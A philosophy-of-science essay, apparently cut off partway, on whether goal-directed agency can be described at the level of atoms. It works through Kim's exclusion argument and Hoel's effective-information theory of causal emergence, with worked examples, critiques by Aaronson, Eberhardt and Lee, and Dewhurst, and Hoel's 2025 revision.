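# Agency and intentionality in physical systems: can goal-directed behaviour be described at the level of atoms?

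## The question and the concepts it needs

Agency is the capacity to act for a goal. People have it, animals seem to have it, and many people now speak of some machines as though they had it too. This is puzzling because people, animals and machines all consist of particles, and physics describes particles as having mass, charge and position but no goals. Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, counts something as an agent if it can choose and control what it does for its own purposes or reasons, and notes that people arguing from physics often dismiss the idea as unscientific. A looser definition is enough to begin with, in which an agent is a system that someone describes as acting to bring something about. Its intention is the outcome it acts to bring about, as opposed to a side effect.

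A woman sees a glass of water on the table and reaches for it because she wants a drink. We can also describe the same event in terms of particles alone. At the start, the particles of her body, the glass, the table and the air have certain positions and velocities. Forces between them change the velocities, the velocities change the positions, and by the end a dense, arm-shaped region has moved forty centimetres and touches a hollow cylinder of silica. Other descriptions fall between these two. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* gives one for a woman eating a peach, in which her arm muscles contract because motor neurons have released neurotransmitters where nerve meets muscle.

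The particle description includes every movement, but it doesn't distinguish the drink from the other effects of the reach. The reach also pushed some air aside, warmed a muscle and cast a shadow on the table, and at the level of particles these outcomes have the same status as the hand's arrival at the glass. A record of this one trajectory also leaves out the fact that she would have reached further to the left if the glass had stood there. Someone could work this out from the laws of motion, but only by thinking to try the other starting arrangement, which requires already knowing which particles make up a glass.

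### Three questions

Whether atoms are enough to describe the reach depends on the description's purpose, and people tend to use the same name for at least three different questions.

One question is whether the atomic description predicts the behaviour. If the laws are deterministic, a complete list of positions and velocities fixes where every particle will be a second later, and if the laws are probabilistic, it fixes the odds. Nobody could carry out that calculation for a human body, but this is a limit on people and computers, not on the physics. The calculation also yields only positions, so anyone who wants to know whether a person took a glass has to translate those positions into a description of actions. In *Emergence*, the philosopher Jaegwon Kim (2006) gives an example about pain. If we know that Jones's C-fibres (a type of nerve fibre) will fire at noon, we can predict that Jones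 will be in pain at noon only by adding the premise that anyone whose C-fibres fire is in pain, and that premise is not about fibres alone. Kim therefore distinguishes the claim that the parts determine a property of the whole from the claim that someone who knew only the parts could deduce that property.

Another question is whether the atomic description identifies causes. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring rain, so good prediction doesn't guarantee that we have found a cause. Even perfect prediction might not guarantee it. In Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, the neuroscientist Larissa Albantakis disputes a view she often hears from physicists, that given the exact state of the universe one could predict everything to the end of time and would have no reason to speak of causes. She objects that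 such a prediction gives the next state of the whole universe without showing which groups of elements within it form entities that act on one another.

Another question is whether a system is an agent at all and, if so, what its goal is. A landslide that buries a road has a large-scale cause, heavy rain on a steep slope, but nobody thinks the hillside had a goal. The woman might be reaching for the glass to drink from it or to clear the table, and her arm could move the same way for the first half-second in either case. A goal may also be partly something the describer adds. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and goals, works on systems whose inner workings the predictor knows nothing about.

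A bacterium, a chess-playing pattern and a language model need not get the same answer on all three, and it is easy to confuse one with another. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist who has worked with Albantakis, told Quanta Magazine that it may be impossible to guess a person's atomic state twelve hours ahead from their current one, but a physiological description makes it easy to predict at midday that they will be asleep twelve hours later. This is a point about prediction, but Hoel offers it as an example of higher-level causation, which he says makes "your agent description" real. He may be right to move from prediction to causation, and from causation to the reality of agents, but each step needs its own argument.

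### Causal models and levels

A causal model is a set of variables with rules for how each responds when something outside the model sets the others. For example, a model of a light switch and a bulb has two variables and the rule that the bulb is lit exactly when the switch is on.

An intervention sets a variable from outside to see what changes, written do(X = x) in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation. Turning on the switch, do(switch = on), lights the bulb, but unscrewing the bulb, do(bulb = off), doesn't move the switch. Observation alone would not reveal this difference, because the switch and bulb go on and off together when nobody interferes.

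A microstate is a state of the system in the finest description being used, such as the position and velocity of every molecule in the glass of water. A macrostate is a group of microstates that a description treats as one, such as "water at 20 °C", which covers an enormous number of molecular arrangements. In *When the map is better than the territory*, Hoel (2016) gives the example of an action potential, the electrical pulse of a nerve cell, which is a macrostate of the ion channel openings in the cell's membrane. Which description is finest depends on the model. A neuroscientist who starts from single neurons treats firing patterns as microstates, but to a chemist each firing pattern is a macrostate that covers many molecular arrangements.

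A coarse-graining is a rule that assigns each microstate to a macrostate. For ten neurons, each either firing or silent, one coarse-graining counts how many fire and ignores which ones. This reduces the 1,024 possible patterns to eleven counts, from zero to ten, and a count of six covers 210 patterns.

Coarse-graining also changes what an intervention is. Nobody can set ten neurons to "six firing" without setting them to some particular pattern of six. Hoel therefore defines a coarse intervention as an average over the fine ones:

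do(count = 6) = (1/210) × the sum of do(pattern) over all 210 patterns with six neurons firing

The modeller chooses to give all 210 patterns equal weight here, although a living brain need not visit them equally often.

Supervenience is the relation in which the lower-level facts fix the higher-level ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Mona Lisa printed by a dot-matrix printer. Once the dots are on the page, the picture is there too, and nobody can change the picture without changing the dots. But a dot could shift slightly without changing the picture, so the picture does not fix the dots. Supervenience also differs from causation, because the dots do not produce the picture a moment later. Hoel applies supervenience to whole models, so that the microscopic causal model of a system fixes every coarser model of it.

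Multiple realisation means that different lower-level states can give the same higher-level state, as when a human and a shark are both hungry for fish but have different neural activity. It happens within one person too. A slightly different pattern of neurons could have given the woman the same thirst, and her hand would still have gone to the glass.

### The exclusion argument

Multiple realisation is a reason to think that wanting a drink is something other than any one brain state. Supervenience ties it to brain states all the same. Many philosophers of mind hold both views, a position known as nonreductive physicalism, and Kim argued that they cannot also say that wanting a drink moves the arm. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *The “Supervenience Argument”*, reconstruct the 2005 version of his argument premise by premise. Slightly shortened, and with the glass of water in place of letters,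 it goes like this:

1. Suppose that the woman's wanting a drink causes her arm to move.
2. Her wanting supervenes on some physical state of her brain at that moment. Call that state B.
3. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. For the arm movement the obvious candidate is B, because B is enough for the wanting and, by step 1, the wanting is enough for the movement.
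4. The wanting is not identical with B, since other brain states could have realised it.
5. No event has more than one sufficient cause at a given time, unless independent causes happen to converge on it, as when someone drops a lit match in a house just as lightning strikes the roof.
6. The wanting and B are not independent in that way, because B brings the wanting with it.
7. So the wanting does not cause the arm to move, which contradicts step 1.

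If B is already enough, the wanting has nothing left to cause. In *Making Sense of Emergence*, Kim (1999) asks why the underlying state can't "do all the work". Support for the premise about physical causes, often called the completeness of physics, comes partly from conservation laws, which seem to leave no room for influences from outside physics, and partly from neuroscientists' record of finding neural causes of behaviour.

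Kim argues that causing a higher-level property always means causing the lower-level conditions it arises from. A sculptor makes a block of marble beautiful by giving it a certain shape, and a bee sting causes pain by making nerve fibres fire. Saying that the wanting at least causes a decision to reach therefore doesn't help, because it could do so only by causing the brain state that the decision arises from, and that brain state has a sufficient physical cause of its own.

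Each of the main premises has opponents. Epiphenomenalists accept the conclusion and say that wants cause nothing. Dualists who believe that minds act on bodies reject the completeness of physics. Reductionists reject step 4 and say that the wanting is itself a physical state, so it does move the arm. Kim's argument tends to support reductionism. Mendola (2022) summarises it in *Property Identity and the Supervenience Argument* as the claim that, if physicalism is true, mental properties have effects only when they are identical to physical ones.

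Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, questions the remaining step, the exclusion principle (step 5). Block thinks talk of causal work is misleading because it suggests a fixed quantity to be divided between the levels. If causation rests on laws, and laws at several levels each specify a sufficient cause, the contributions do not add up in that way. Block also objects that the argument applies below the level of neurons. Neurons supervene on molecules, and molecules on atoms, so if the lower level always takes the causal role from the higher, neurons lose it just as wants do. In 2003 Block considered it an open question in physics whether there is a lowest level at all. If there is none, the argument implies that nothing ever causes anything, so even whether cancer has ever killed anyone would depend on the answer to that question.

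Kim accepted that large objects have causal powers. A one-kilogram vase that falls from a window scatters molecules because it has that mass, and no part of the vase weighs one kilogram. But the vase's mass is just the sum of the masses of its parts, and wanting a drink is not obviously a sum of anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* points out that the argument threatens every property that different physical states can realise, including many in biology, geology and meteorology. It therefore applies to a bacterium's search for food as much as to a person's thirst.

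Marras and Yli-Vakkuri see a different problem in Kim's argument. The premise that wanting is irreducible is about properties, whereas the exclusion principle is about events, so Kim needs an extra assumption about when two events are the same event. On their reading, this unstated assumption alone comes close to ruling out nonreductive physicalism.

Much also depends on what "cause" means. The steps above treat a cause as something sufficient for its effect. A cause could instead be a condition without which the effect would not have happened. Kim held that the conclusion still follows on this definition, but multiple realisation makes this doubtful. Block imagines that for ten years Cain and Abel had eaten the same kinds of food, but made of different individual molecules from those they actually ate. Cain would still have strangled Abel, and Abel would still have died, but the particular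 molecular events that actually occurred would not have taken place. By this test, the strangling looks like a better candidate for the cause than the exact arrangement of molecules, and the wanting may be a better candidate than B.

### Hoel's claim and the reductionist answer

In a discussion of his 2017 essay *Agent Above, Atom Below* on the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi) forum, Hoel explained that he uses the exclusion argument as a stand-in for a more general problem about causal structure, information and the choice of model. Although he disagrees with reductionists, he accepts supervenience and so agrees with them about where the particles go.

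He claims that for some systems, including agents, a coarser causal model captures more of the causal structure than the finest one does, as measured in bits by a quantity called effective information. On this view, describing an agent in terms of atoms "will always be a failure of causal model fitting". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave Quanta Magazine the reductionist answer after reading the essay. He said that people of course move to higher levels to make predictions and tell useful causal stories, and that even the most orthodox reductionist can accept this without creating a problem for physics.

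## An eight-state system: when a coarser causal model carries more information

Hoel's claim about agents rests on a measurement that can be made by hand for a system with eight states. This system is Hoel's first example of a coarse model scoring higher than a fine one. When the system is in any of states 1 to 7, it has a 1/7 chance of moving next to each of those seven states, including the one it is already in. When it is in state 8, it stays there. The system does not resemble an agent, but it shows where the extra information in the coarse model comes from.

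The fine model of this system is a table of 64 probabilities, one for each pair of present and next states. The coarse model treats states 1 to 7 as one macrostate, A, and state 8 as another, B. A is always followed by A, and B by B. By Hoel's measure, the coarse model has almost twice as much effective information as the fine one.

### How to calculate effective information

Effective information (EI) is a difference between two amounts of uncertainty. Information theorists measure uncertainty as entropy, written H, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among eight equally likely states has 3 bits, and an outcome that is certain has none. In general:

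H = the sum, over all possible outcomes, of p × log2(1/p)

Suppose an experimenter sets a system to each of its n states equally often, in random order, and records the state that follows. H(next) is the uncertainty about the next state for someone who doesn't know which state the experimenter chose. H(next | intervention) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who does know. EI is the difference:

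EI = H(next) − H(next | intervention)

Effective information is the mutual information between interventions and their effects when the experimenter sets the system to each of its states with equal probability. Hoel compares this to a randomised trial. Because the experimenter chooses the states, it makes no difference how often the system would have visited them by itself.

In a system with four states, EI is 2 bits, the maximum, if each state leads to a unique successor. EI is zero if every state leads to all four with equal probability, because no intervention changes the probabilities of the next state. EI is also zero if all four states lead to the same one. The system is then perfectly predictable, but interventions still have no effect on the next state.

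So there are two ways for a system to fall short of the maximum, and Hoel gives each a number between 0 and 1:

determinism = 1 − H(next | intervention) / log2 n

degeneracy = 1 − H(next) / log2 n

Determinism is low when the same state can lead to many different ones. Degeneracy is high when different states lead to the same one. Subtracting degeneracy from determinism gives the effectiveness of the model, and EI is the effectiveness multiplied by a term for size:

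effectiveness = determinism − degeneracy

EI = effectiveness × log2 n

A two-position switch that controls a bulb perfectly has an effectiveness of 1 and an EI of 1 bit. A dial with 256 positions, each giving a different brightness, also has an effectiveness of 1, but its larger size term gives it an EI of 8 bits. A coarse model has fewer states than the fine model it summarises, so its size term is smaller. It can have a higher EI only if its effectiveness is enough higher to make up for this.

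### Where the coarse model gains

When the experimenter sets the eight-state chain uniformly, it is equally likely to be in any of the eight states at the next step, so H(next) is 3 bits. Someone who knows that the experimenter chose state 8 has no uncertainty left. Someone who knows that the experimenter chose one of the other seven still has seven equally likely outcomes to consider, which is log2 7, or 2.81 bits. Therefore:

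EI (fine) = 3 − (7/8) × 2.81 = 0.54 bits

The effective information is 0.54 bits, though Hoel prints 0.55. Dividing by the maximum of 3 bits gives an effectiveness of 0.18. The shortfall from 1 is entirely due to noise, since determinism is 0.18 and degeneracy is zero. Setting the system to state 8 provides 3 bits of information about the next state, while setting it to any other state provides only 0.19.

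In the coarse model, the experimenter sets A half the time and B half the time. The next state is equally likely to be A or B, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the intervention removes all of it, so EI is 1 bit. The size term falls from 3 to 1, but the effectiveness rises from 0.18 to 1. Hoel calls such a gain in EI causal emergence.

The gap widens if the noisy group is larger. With 999 states moving at random among themselves and one that stays put, the fine model has an EI of about 0.01 bits, while the two-state model still has 1 bit. The states in the group don't have to be identical. Hoel gives a second chain in which each of the first seven states has its own transition probabilities within the group. The fine model then has 0.81 bits, and the best coarse model is still A and B, with 1 bit.

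A coarser model can carry more information even when the system has no randomness. Another of Hoel's examples is a network of six AND gates, components that switch on if both of their inputs were on a moment earlier. The network is deterministic, but many of its 64 possible states lead to the same successor. Its degeneracy is 0.59, so its effectiveness is 0.41 and its EI is 2.43 bits. The best coarse model has an EI of 3 bits and an effectiveness of 1.

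In one wiring that produces these figures, the gates form three pairs, and both gates in a pair take their inputs from the same pair. Both turn on if that pair was fully on, and otherwise both turn off. When the experimenter sets the gates at random, each pair is fully on only a quarter of the time, so the next state of each pair carries 0.81 bits, and the three pairs carry 2.43. The coarser model counts a pair as "on" if both gates are on and "off" in the other three cases, which makes the network three perfect switches. If the experimenter sets each switch on half the time instead of a quarter, the three carry 3 bits.

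### Coarse models as codes

Hoel explains the gain by comparing a causal model to a noisy communication channel. In the 1940s, Claude Shannon showed that a noisy channel can carry messages reliably if the sender encodes them suitably, up to a maximum rate called the channel's capacity. A table of transition probabilities has the same mathematical form as a noisy channel, with interventions as the inputs and next states as the outputs.

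In a smaller version of the chain, three states move at random among themselves and a fourth stays put. A sender could encode the twelve-digit message 001011010011 by letting each of the four states stand for two binary digits. The message would take six steps, but the receiver would probably get much of it wrong, because the first three states all have the same effects. If instead any of the first three states stood for 0 and the fourth stood for 1, the message would take twelve steps but arrive without error. EI is 0.81 bits in the fine model of this system and 1 bit in the coarse one. Hoel has since said that emergence is the addition of this kind of error correction to causal relationships.

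The comparison is mathematically exact, but it doesn't clearly favour the coarse model. In Shannon's theory, capacity is a property of the channel, and the sender reaches it by choosing how often to use each input. The four-state channel has a capacity of 1 bit whether or not anyone groups its states. A sender who never groups the states can reach that capacity by using the fourth state half the time.

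Hoel describes a coarse model as a way of changing how often each fine state is set. Leaving states out of the model has the same effect. In another eight-state chain, six states move at random to any of the eight and the other two stay where they are. The full model carries 0.63 bits of information, while a model of only the two stable states carries 1 bit, even though it groups no states together.

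Hoel also notes that in some systems a coarser model cannot carry more information. In a symmetric channel, every state has the same probabilities in a different order and no next state is favoured overall, so uniform inputs already reach the capacity. The clearest case is a system in which every state leads to its own unique successor. Hoel leaves open whether the basic laws of physics have that form.

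### Aaronson's objection

In a June 2017 blog post, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, Aaronson attributed the whole gain to the choice of interventions. He used a variant of the chain in which states 1 to 7 all lead to state 1. This system is deterministic and highly degenerate, whereas Hoel's is noisy and not degenerate, but its fine and coarse models have the same EI as Hoel's, 0.54 bits and 1 bit respectively.

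The two figures come from different experiments. In the fine model, the experimenter sets state 8 one time in eight. In the coarse model, the experimenter sets B, which is just another name for state 8, one time in two. Aaronson called the result a "normalization issue" and proposed that the distribution over coarse states should follow from the distribution over fine ones. A would then have a probability of 7/8 and B of 1/8. There is no uncertainty about the next macrostate once the present one is known, so the coarse model's score is just the entropy of that uneven choice:

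(7/8) × log2(8/7) + (1/8) × log2 8 = 0.54 bits

Both models now score the same. The correction also works on the AND gates wired in pairs. If each pair is fully on a quarter of the time in both models, both score 2.43 bits.

We can also match the experiments in the other direction, by applying the coarse model's even split between A and B to the fine model. The experimenter then sets state 8 half the time and each of the other seven states one time in fourteen. H(next) is 2.40 bits and H(next | intervention) is 1.40 bits, so the fine model of Hoel's chain scores 1 bit, the same as the coarse model. The two models score equally under any experiment they share.

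Aaronson mentions a general reason for this in connection with the data-processing inequality, a theorem stating that processing either of two variables cannot increase the information one carries about the other. A macrostate is a processed microstate, since the exact state determines its group but not the reverse. So for any single choice of how often to set each fine state, the coarse description can carry at most as much information as the fine one.

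### Hoel's reply

In *A primer on causal emergence*, Hoel answered that Aaronson's matching rule gives absurd results for ordinary causes. Suppose a light switch controls a bulb perfectly, but seven times as many arrangements of its atoms count as "up" as count as "down". Under the rule, an experimenter would have to set the switch to "up" seven times as often, and its effect on the bulb would measure 0.54 bits. In practice, an experimenter can find out what the switch does without counting atoms, by trying it up and down equally often. Similarly, a doctor testing a drug assigns patients to treatment or placebo without regard to how many molecular states each group contains.

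Hoel also objected to matching the fine experiment to the coarse one. If we set state 8 half the time because it forms a group by itself, we have already used the coarse model to plan the fine experiment. The problem is clearer when the coarse model leaves out an element of the system. Matching the experiments would then mean leaving that element out of the fine model too, so it would no longer be the fine model.

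Hoel is right about the switch. How strongly a switch controls a bulb shouldn't depend on the number of ways to arrange its atoms, and 1 bit is a sensible figure for it. But Aaronson's argument doesn't depend on 0.54 being the right figure, only on comparing the two models under the same experiment. An experimenter who sets the switch up half the time and down half the time also sets its atoms each time, and a record of their exact arrangement would carry at least 1 bit about what happened next. So the fine model contains everything in the coarse one. It scores lower because the uniform distribution puts seven trials out of eight in states that all do the same thing.

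The coarse model is useful because it specifies which distinctions to ignore when choosing interventions. Someone who had only the table of 64 probabilities would have to work this out. But the table determines the answer, and a reductionist can accept all of this.

In the paper, Hoel had also offered the defence that nature itself might act on a system in a pattern that happens to be uniform over the macrostates. Aaronson replied that unknown influences could equally well follow many other patterns. Both are right, so whether a real system has more information at the coarse level depends on what acts on it and how often, which the system's transition probabilities don't show.

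Hoel conceded in the primer that nobody had proved EI to be the unique or best measure of causation. He suggested that Aaronson should instead have argued that the uniform distribution makes EI artificial, and that a better measure might show no emergence.

### Groups of equal size

The data-processing inequality also shows which coarse-grainings could raise EI. Suppose every macrostate contains the same number of microstates. Let X be the microstate the experimenter sets, with all n microstates equally likely, and let Y be the microstate that follows. Let U and V be the macrostates that contain X and Y, respectively.

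1. Because the groups are equally large, a uniform choice of X makes U uniform as well. The fine experiment and the coarse experiment are therefore the same.
2. A uniform choice of X gives equal weight to the microstates in each group, just as Hoel's coarse interventions do, so the chance of each V following each U is exactly the chance in the coarse model. The coarse model's EI is the mutual information between U and V.
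3. U is a function of X, and V is a function of Y. By the data-processing inequality, the mutual information between U and V can't exceed the mutual information between X and Y.
4. The mutual information between X and Y is the fine model's EI. So the coarse model's EI can't be higher.

A rise in EI therefore requires groups of unequal size. In the eight-state chain, one group contains seven states and the other contains one. In the paired AND gates, the macrostate with all three pairs off covers 27 arrangements of the gates, and the one with all three on covers only one.

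This makes EI sensitive to how much irrelevant detail a model includes, which has little to do with causes. Suppose a modeller notices that state 8 also comes in seven varieties and that the system moves at random among them. The fine model now has fourteen states in two groups of seven, and its EI is 1 bit. The causal emergence has disappeared, although only the description of state 8 has changed.

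### Two published criticisms

Eberhardt and Lee (2022) argue in *Causal Emergence* that interventions on the coarse models' macrostates can be seriously ambiguous, because a group can contain states with different effects. They also object that the result depends on whether one groups the states before or after skipping time steps. They argue that any account of causation at several scales should avoid both problems.

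In one three-state system, state P moves to P or Q with equal chance. State Q moves to P half the time, stays at Q 30% of the time and moves to R 20% of the time. State R stays put. The fine model has an effective information (EI) of 0.74 bits, and grouping P and Q raises it to 0.76, so the grouped model is better by Hoel's criterion. But the effect of setting the system to "P or Q" depends on which of the two states it is in. From P it can't reach R in one step, while from Q it has a 20% chance. The coarse model gives a 10% chance because Hoel's rule weights P and Q equally, and that figure is correct for neither state.

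Over two steps, the coarse model gives a 90% × 90%, or 81%, chance of remaining in the group. Following P and Q separately, and averaging only at the start, gives 82%. The coarse model's figure is too low because it assumes that the system is evenly spread over P and Q again at the second step, when it is more likely to be in P. The difference is small here, but it means that the coarse model isn't quite a model of the same system.

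Neither complaint affects the original chain, because all seven states in the group have the same effects. But in something like a brain, two firing patterns that count as the same thought would rarely have exactly the same consequences, so both complaints affect any attempt to apply EI there.

In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, the philosopher Joe Dewhurst (2020) accepts the calculations but questions what they establish. Any intervention on a macrostate is also an intervention on some microstate, Dewhurst points out, so if the coarse level had additional causal power, there should be some corresponding change at the fine level. But grouping the system's states changes only our description of it. Dewhurst concludes that the emergence is epistemic, meaning that it concerns what we can explain and predict.

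Dewhurst doesn't consider this result trivial, because some groupings pick out stable regularities and others don't, and which ones do is an objective matter. EI could therefore help scientists find the right level at which to study a system. But he thinks it can't show that mental states have causal powers beyond those of the underlying neurons. His argument relies on supervenience, which Hoel accepts, and doesn't depend on how EI is defined, so replacing EI with a better measure wouldn't answer it.

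### The 2025 version

Hoel has nevertheless replaced EI. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) acknowledges that critics had objected to the uniform distribution, and adds his own objection that the original theory picked out a single best scale and ignored all the others. The new theory starts from two quantities that, according to Hoel, appear in some form in over a dozen measures of causation from philosophy, statistics and psychology.

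Sufficiency is the chance of the effect given the cause:

sufficiency = P(effect | cause)

Necessity is high when the effect would be unlikely without that cause:

necessity = 1 − P(effect | some other cause in the model)

Hoel's example is a neuron. Because of molecular noise, an incoming signal isn't sufficient to produce one exact exchange of ions across the cell's membrane, but it may well be sufficient to make the neuron fire.

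To score a whole model, Hoel averages sufficiency and necessity over all of its transitions, adds the two averages and subtracts 1, so that a perfect model scores 1. He also uses a second form, which replaces sufficiency with determinism and necessity with 1 minus degeneracy. This form is exactly the effectiveness from the original theory. The main change is the removal of the size term, so a coarse model is no longer penalised for having fewer states.

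For the eight-state chain, the fine model scores 0.14 on the measure based on sufficiency and necessity, and 0.18 on effectiveness. The coarse model scores 1 on both.

The second change is that Hoel now divides causation among scales instead of awarding it all to one. He follows a path from the fine model to the coarse one, grouping a little more at each step, and credits each scale with the amount by which it improves on the one before. In the eight-state chain, we can put states 1 to 7 into six groups, then five, and so on, while always keeping state 8 separate. The results depend only on how many states the model has left:

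| States in the model | EI (bits) | Effectiveness | Gain over the previous scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.18 | – |
| 7 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

About half of the total gain comes at the last step, so Hoel would call this system "top-heavy". Other systems stop gaining earlier. In one of his eight-state examples, four states have identical effects. Merging those four raises effectiveness from 0.66 to 1, and further grouping adds nothing. Hoel also calculates how evenly the gains are spread along the path and uses the result as a measure of complexity.

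This changes the theory's answer to the exclusion argument. The original version attributed all causation to the scale with the most EI, so Hoel had in effect reversed Kim's conclusion and excluded the lower level. In the new version, the fine model keeps its 0.18 and the coarser ones add to it. This is less paradoxical, but it assumes that causation is a quantity that can be divided among levels, which Block rejected.

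The new paper also addresses one of Eberhardt and Lee's complaints. Hoel discards any coarse model whose predictions diverge from the fine model's within five steps, which would rule out the grouping of P and Q above.

In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) extended the method from one path to all of them. Eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways. For each grouping, they take its effectiveness and subtract the highest effectiveness of any finer grouping beneath it. A grouping, or scale, contributes if the result is positive, and the contributing scales form what they call the emergent hierarchy. In a system with five states (one that the system only leaves, two that form a cycle and two that trap it), only five of the 52 possible scales contribute. The largest contribution comes from the scale that groups the states into those three kinds.

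Jansma and Hoel show that merging states doesn't always raise the new score. One of their systems has six states and an effectiveness of 0.63. Grouping the states in suitable pairs raises the effectiveness to 0.84, while another grouping with the same number of macrostates lowers it to 0.13. They also built systems in which only one coarse scale contributes anything.

The method is less selective on Hoel's original chain. There are 876 ways to group some or all of states 1 to 7 while leaving state 8 alone, and each counts as a contributor because it improves on every model beneath it. The two-state model still makes by far the largest contribution, at 0.42. Together, the 876 contributions add up to about 67, on a scale where a perfect model scores 1. Jansma and Hoel say that the contributions needn't add up to 1, but such a high total makes them hard to read as shares of the system's causation.

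They also dropped the requirement that coarse models stay consistent with the fine model over time, and report that checking for consistency made no significant difference to their results. Dropping the requirement makes the theory vulnerable again to Eberhardt and Lee's objection about time steps.

*Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) uses "causal emergence" in yet another sense, for a measure of how well a feature of the whole system predicts its future compared with the separate parts.

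### Where the two versions disagree

Because the new score leaves out the size term, it can rise when EI falls. Suppose a system has three bits. At each step, every bit copies the current majority value, with a 10% chance of error. The fine model has eight states, and the coarse model has two, "mostly 0" and "mostly 1".

In the fine model, each bit has an entropy of 0.47 bits once the present majority is known, so H(next | intervention) is 3 × 0.47, or 1.41 bits. Without that knowledge, 000 and 111 each have a probability of 36.5%, and the six mixed patterns each have a probability of 4.5%, so H(next) is 2.27 bits. EI is the difference, 0.86 bits, and effectiveness is 0.86/3, or 0.29.

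In the coarse model, the majority value stays the same unless at least two bits have errors, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. The entropy for that probability is 0.18 bits, so EI is 1 − 0.18, or 0.82 bits. With two states, log2 n is 1, so effectiveness is also 0.82.

| | Fine model (8 states) | Coarse model (2 states) |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Degeneracy | 0.24 | 0 |
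| Effectiveness | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| EI (bits) | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Hoel gives the example of eight states in two separate groups of four, with random movement inside each group. The coarse model is obviously a good description, but EI is 1 bit at both scales, while effectiveness rises from 0.33 to 1. Hoel regards such cases as a fault in EI. The system shows no emergence under the original theory, and couldn't have shown any because both groups contain four states, but it shows a lot under the 2025 version.

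It seems reasonable to say that the majority is what matters in the three-bit system, although the fine model carries slightly more information about what happens next, 0.86 bits against 0.82. It carries more because the exact pattern that follows gives a little extra evidence about the majority before it. The coarse model scores higher only as a proportion of the most information a model of its size could carry.

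### Does the new version still need a uniform distribution?

Hoel and Jansma still use a uniform distribution at every scale in their main calculations. They use the light switch example to argue that a separate randomised trial at each scale is the proper way to find out what the states at that scale do. They also say that emergence in the new version no longer depends on this choice of distribution, and that gains can appear even when the coarse distribution follows from the fine one, as Aaronson wanted it to.

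This is true of the eight-state chain. With A at 7/8 and B at 1/8, the coarse model carries 0.54 bits, the same as the fine model. Effectiveness divides this by 3 in the fine model and by 1 in the coarse one, so it rises from 0.18 to 0.54. This gain is less than half of what it was. Under the same experiment, the coarse model never carries more information than the fine one, so its effectiveness can be higher only because log2 n is smaller.

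Hoel uses the system with two groups of four states to show that gains survive. This is an easy test because the groups are equally large, so a uniform distribution over the fine states already gives a uniform distribution over the groups.

Suppose the chain is changed so that states 1 to 7 form a ring, and each either stays put or moves to the next with equal chance, while state 8 stays put as before. The fine model now carries 2.13 bits and has an effectiveness of 0.71. If the experimenter sets A and B equally often, the two-state model has an effectiveness of 1, and grouping appears to help. If A and B are instead weighted by the number of fine states they contain, seven to one, its effectiveness is 0.54, and the same grouping appears to hurt. For this form of the measure, whether a particular scale adds anything can still depend on how often the experimenter sets each state.

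The form based on sufficiency and necessity does better on the ring. It gives the fine model 0.5 and the two-state model 1, whichever of the two distributions the experimenter uses for the groups. But a cause has to bring about a different effect in each model. From state 3, the system has a 50% chance of being in state 4 next, and it is certain to be somewhere in states 1 to 7. The second effect is much less specific, so a cause can more easily be sufficient for it. The fine model gives both probabilities, the second by adding up the chances for the seven states.

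## Romeo and his atoms: the argument that atomic models of agents fail

In 1890, the psychologist William James contrasted iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet, a passage Quanta Magazine quotes in its article on Hoel's theory. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card and stay there, but if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds a way round. For James, the filings have a fixed path, which may or may not lead to the magnet, while Romeo has a fixed end and can vary the path.

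Hoel's *Agent Above, Atom Below* uses Romeo as its example of an agent. Hoel wrote the essay for a 2017 FQXi competition on how mindless mathematical laws could give rise to aims and intentions. Aguirre, Foster and Merali published expanded versions of the prize-winning entries in *Wandering Towards a Goal*. One reader complained that Hoel had assumed from the first paragraph that agents have goals. Hoel answered that everyone describes people as having goals, and that the real question is whether those goals cause anything or whether the laws governing the particles cause everything that happens.

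### The argument in steps

Hoel answered dozens of readers on the competition's forum. Put together with the essay's main claims, his replies give roughly this argument:

1. The state of an agent's atoms fixes the agent's higher-level state, including its goals.
2. A coarser causal model can still carry more information than the finest one, because it can correct errors in the way a code does.
3. Agents are systems of this kind. They keep their identity while their atoms change, reach the same end by different paths, and correct errors.
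4. Some of an agent's causal structure exists only through its interaction with its environment, so a model of the agent in isolation leaves it out.
5. A model that carries less information than a coarser one, or leaves out part of the causal structure, is a bad fit.
6. So an atomic model of an agent is always a bad fit, and the agent's goals, which belong to the coarser model, are real causes.

Hoel describes the bad fit as overfitting or underfitting. In statistics, a model overfits if it reproduces accidental details of the data used to build it, and underfits if it leaves out real structure. The comparison with overfitting is loose, because an overfitted model predicts new data badly, while an exact atomic model would give the right probabilities from every starting state, including ones nobody had observed.

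An atomic model could be wrong (it makes false predictions), incomplete (it leaves out something that affects the outcome), or merely unwieldy (the information is all there, but nobody could find it). Only the first two would normally count as failures, and the features of agents in steps 3 and 4 differ in which of these charges they support.

### Replacing the atoms

Romeo breathes out carbon dioxide and water, sweats, and takes in new atoms whenever he eats. A month later many of his atoms are different, but he is still Romeo. Biologists call systems that continually rebuild themselves in this way "autopoietic", and Hoel thinks this property makes a system more likely to show causal emergence. He told a reader that a causal relationship between microstates can disappear immediately, while one between macrostates remains stable.

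Suppose a modeller lists every atom in Romeo's body at noon on Monday and writes down how each one responds to the others. By Tuesday, some of those atoms are in the air, and atoms from his supper, which aren't on the list, are helping to move his legs. The model is now incomplete, and its predictions about his legs will be wrong.

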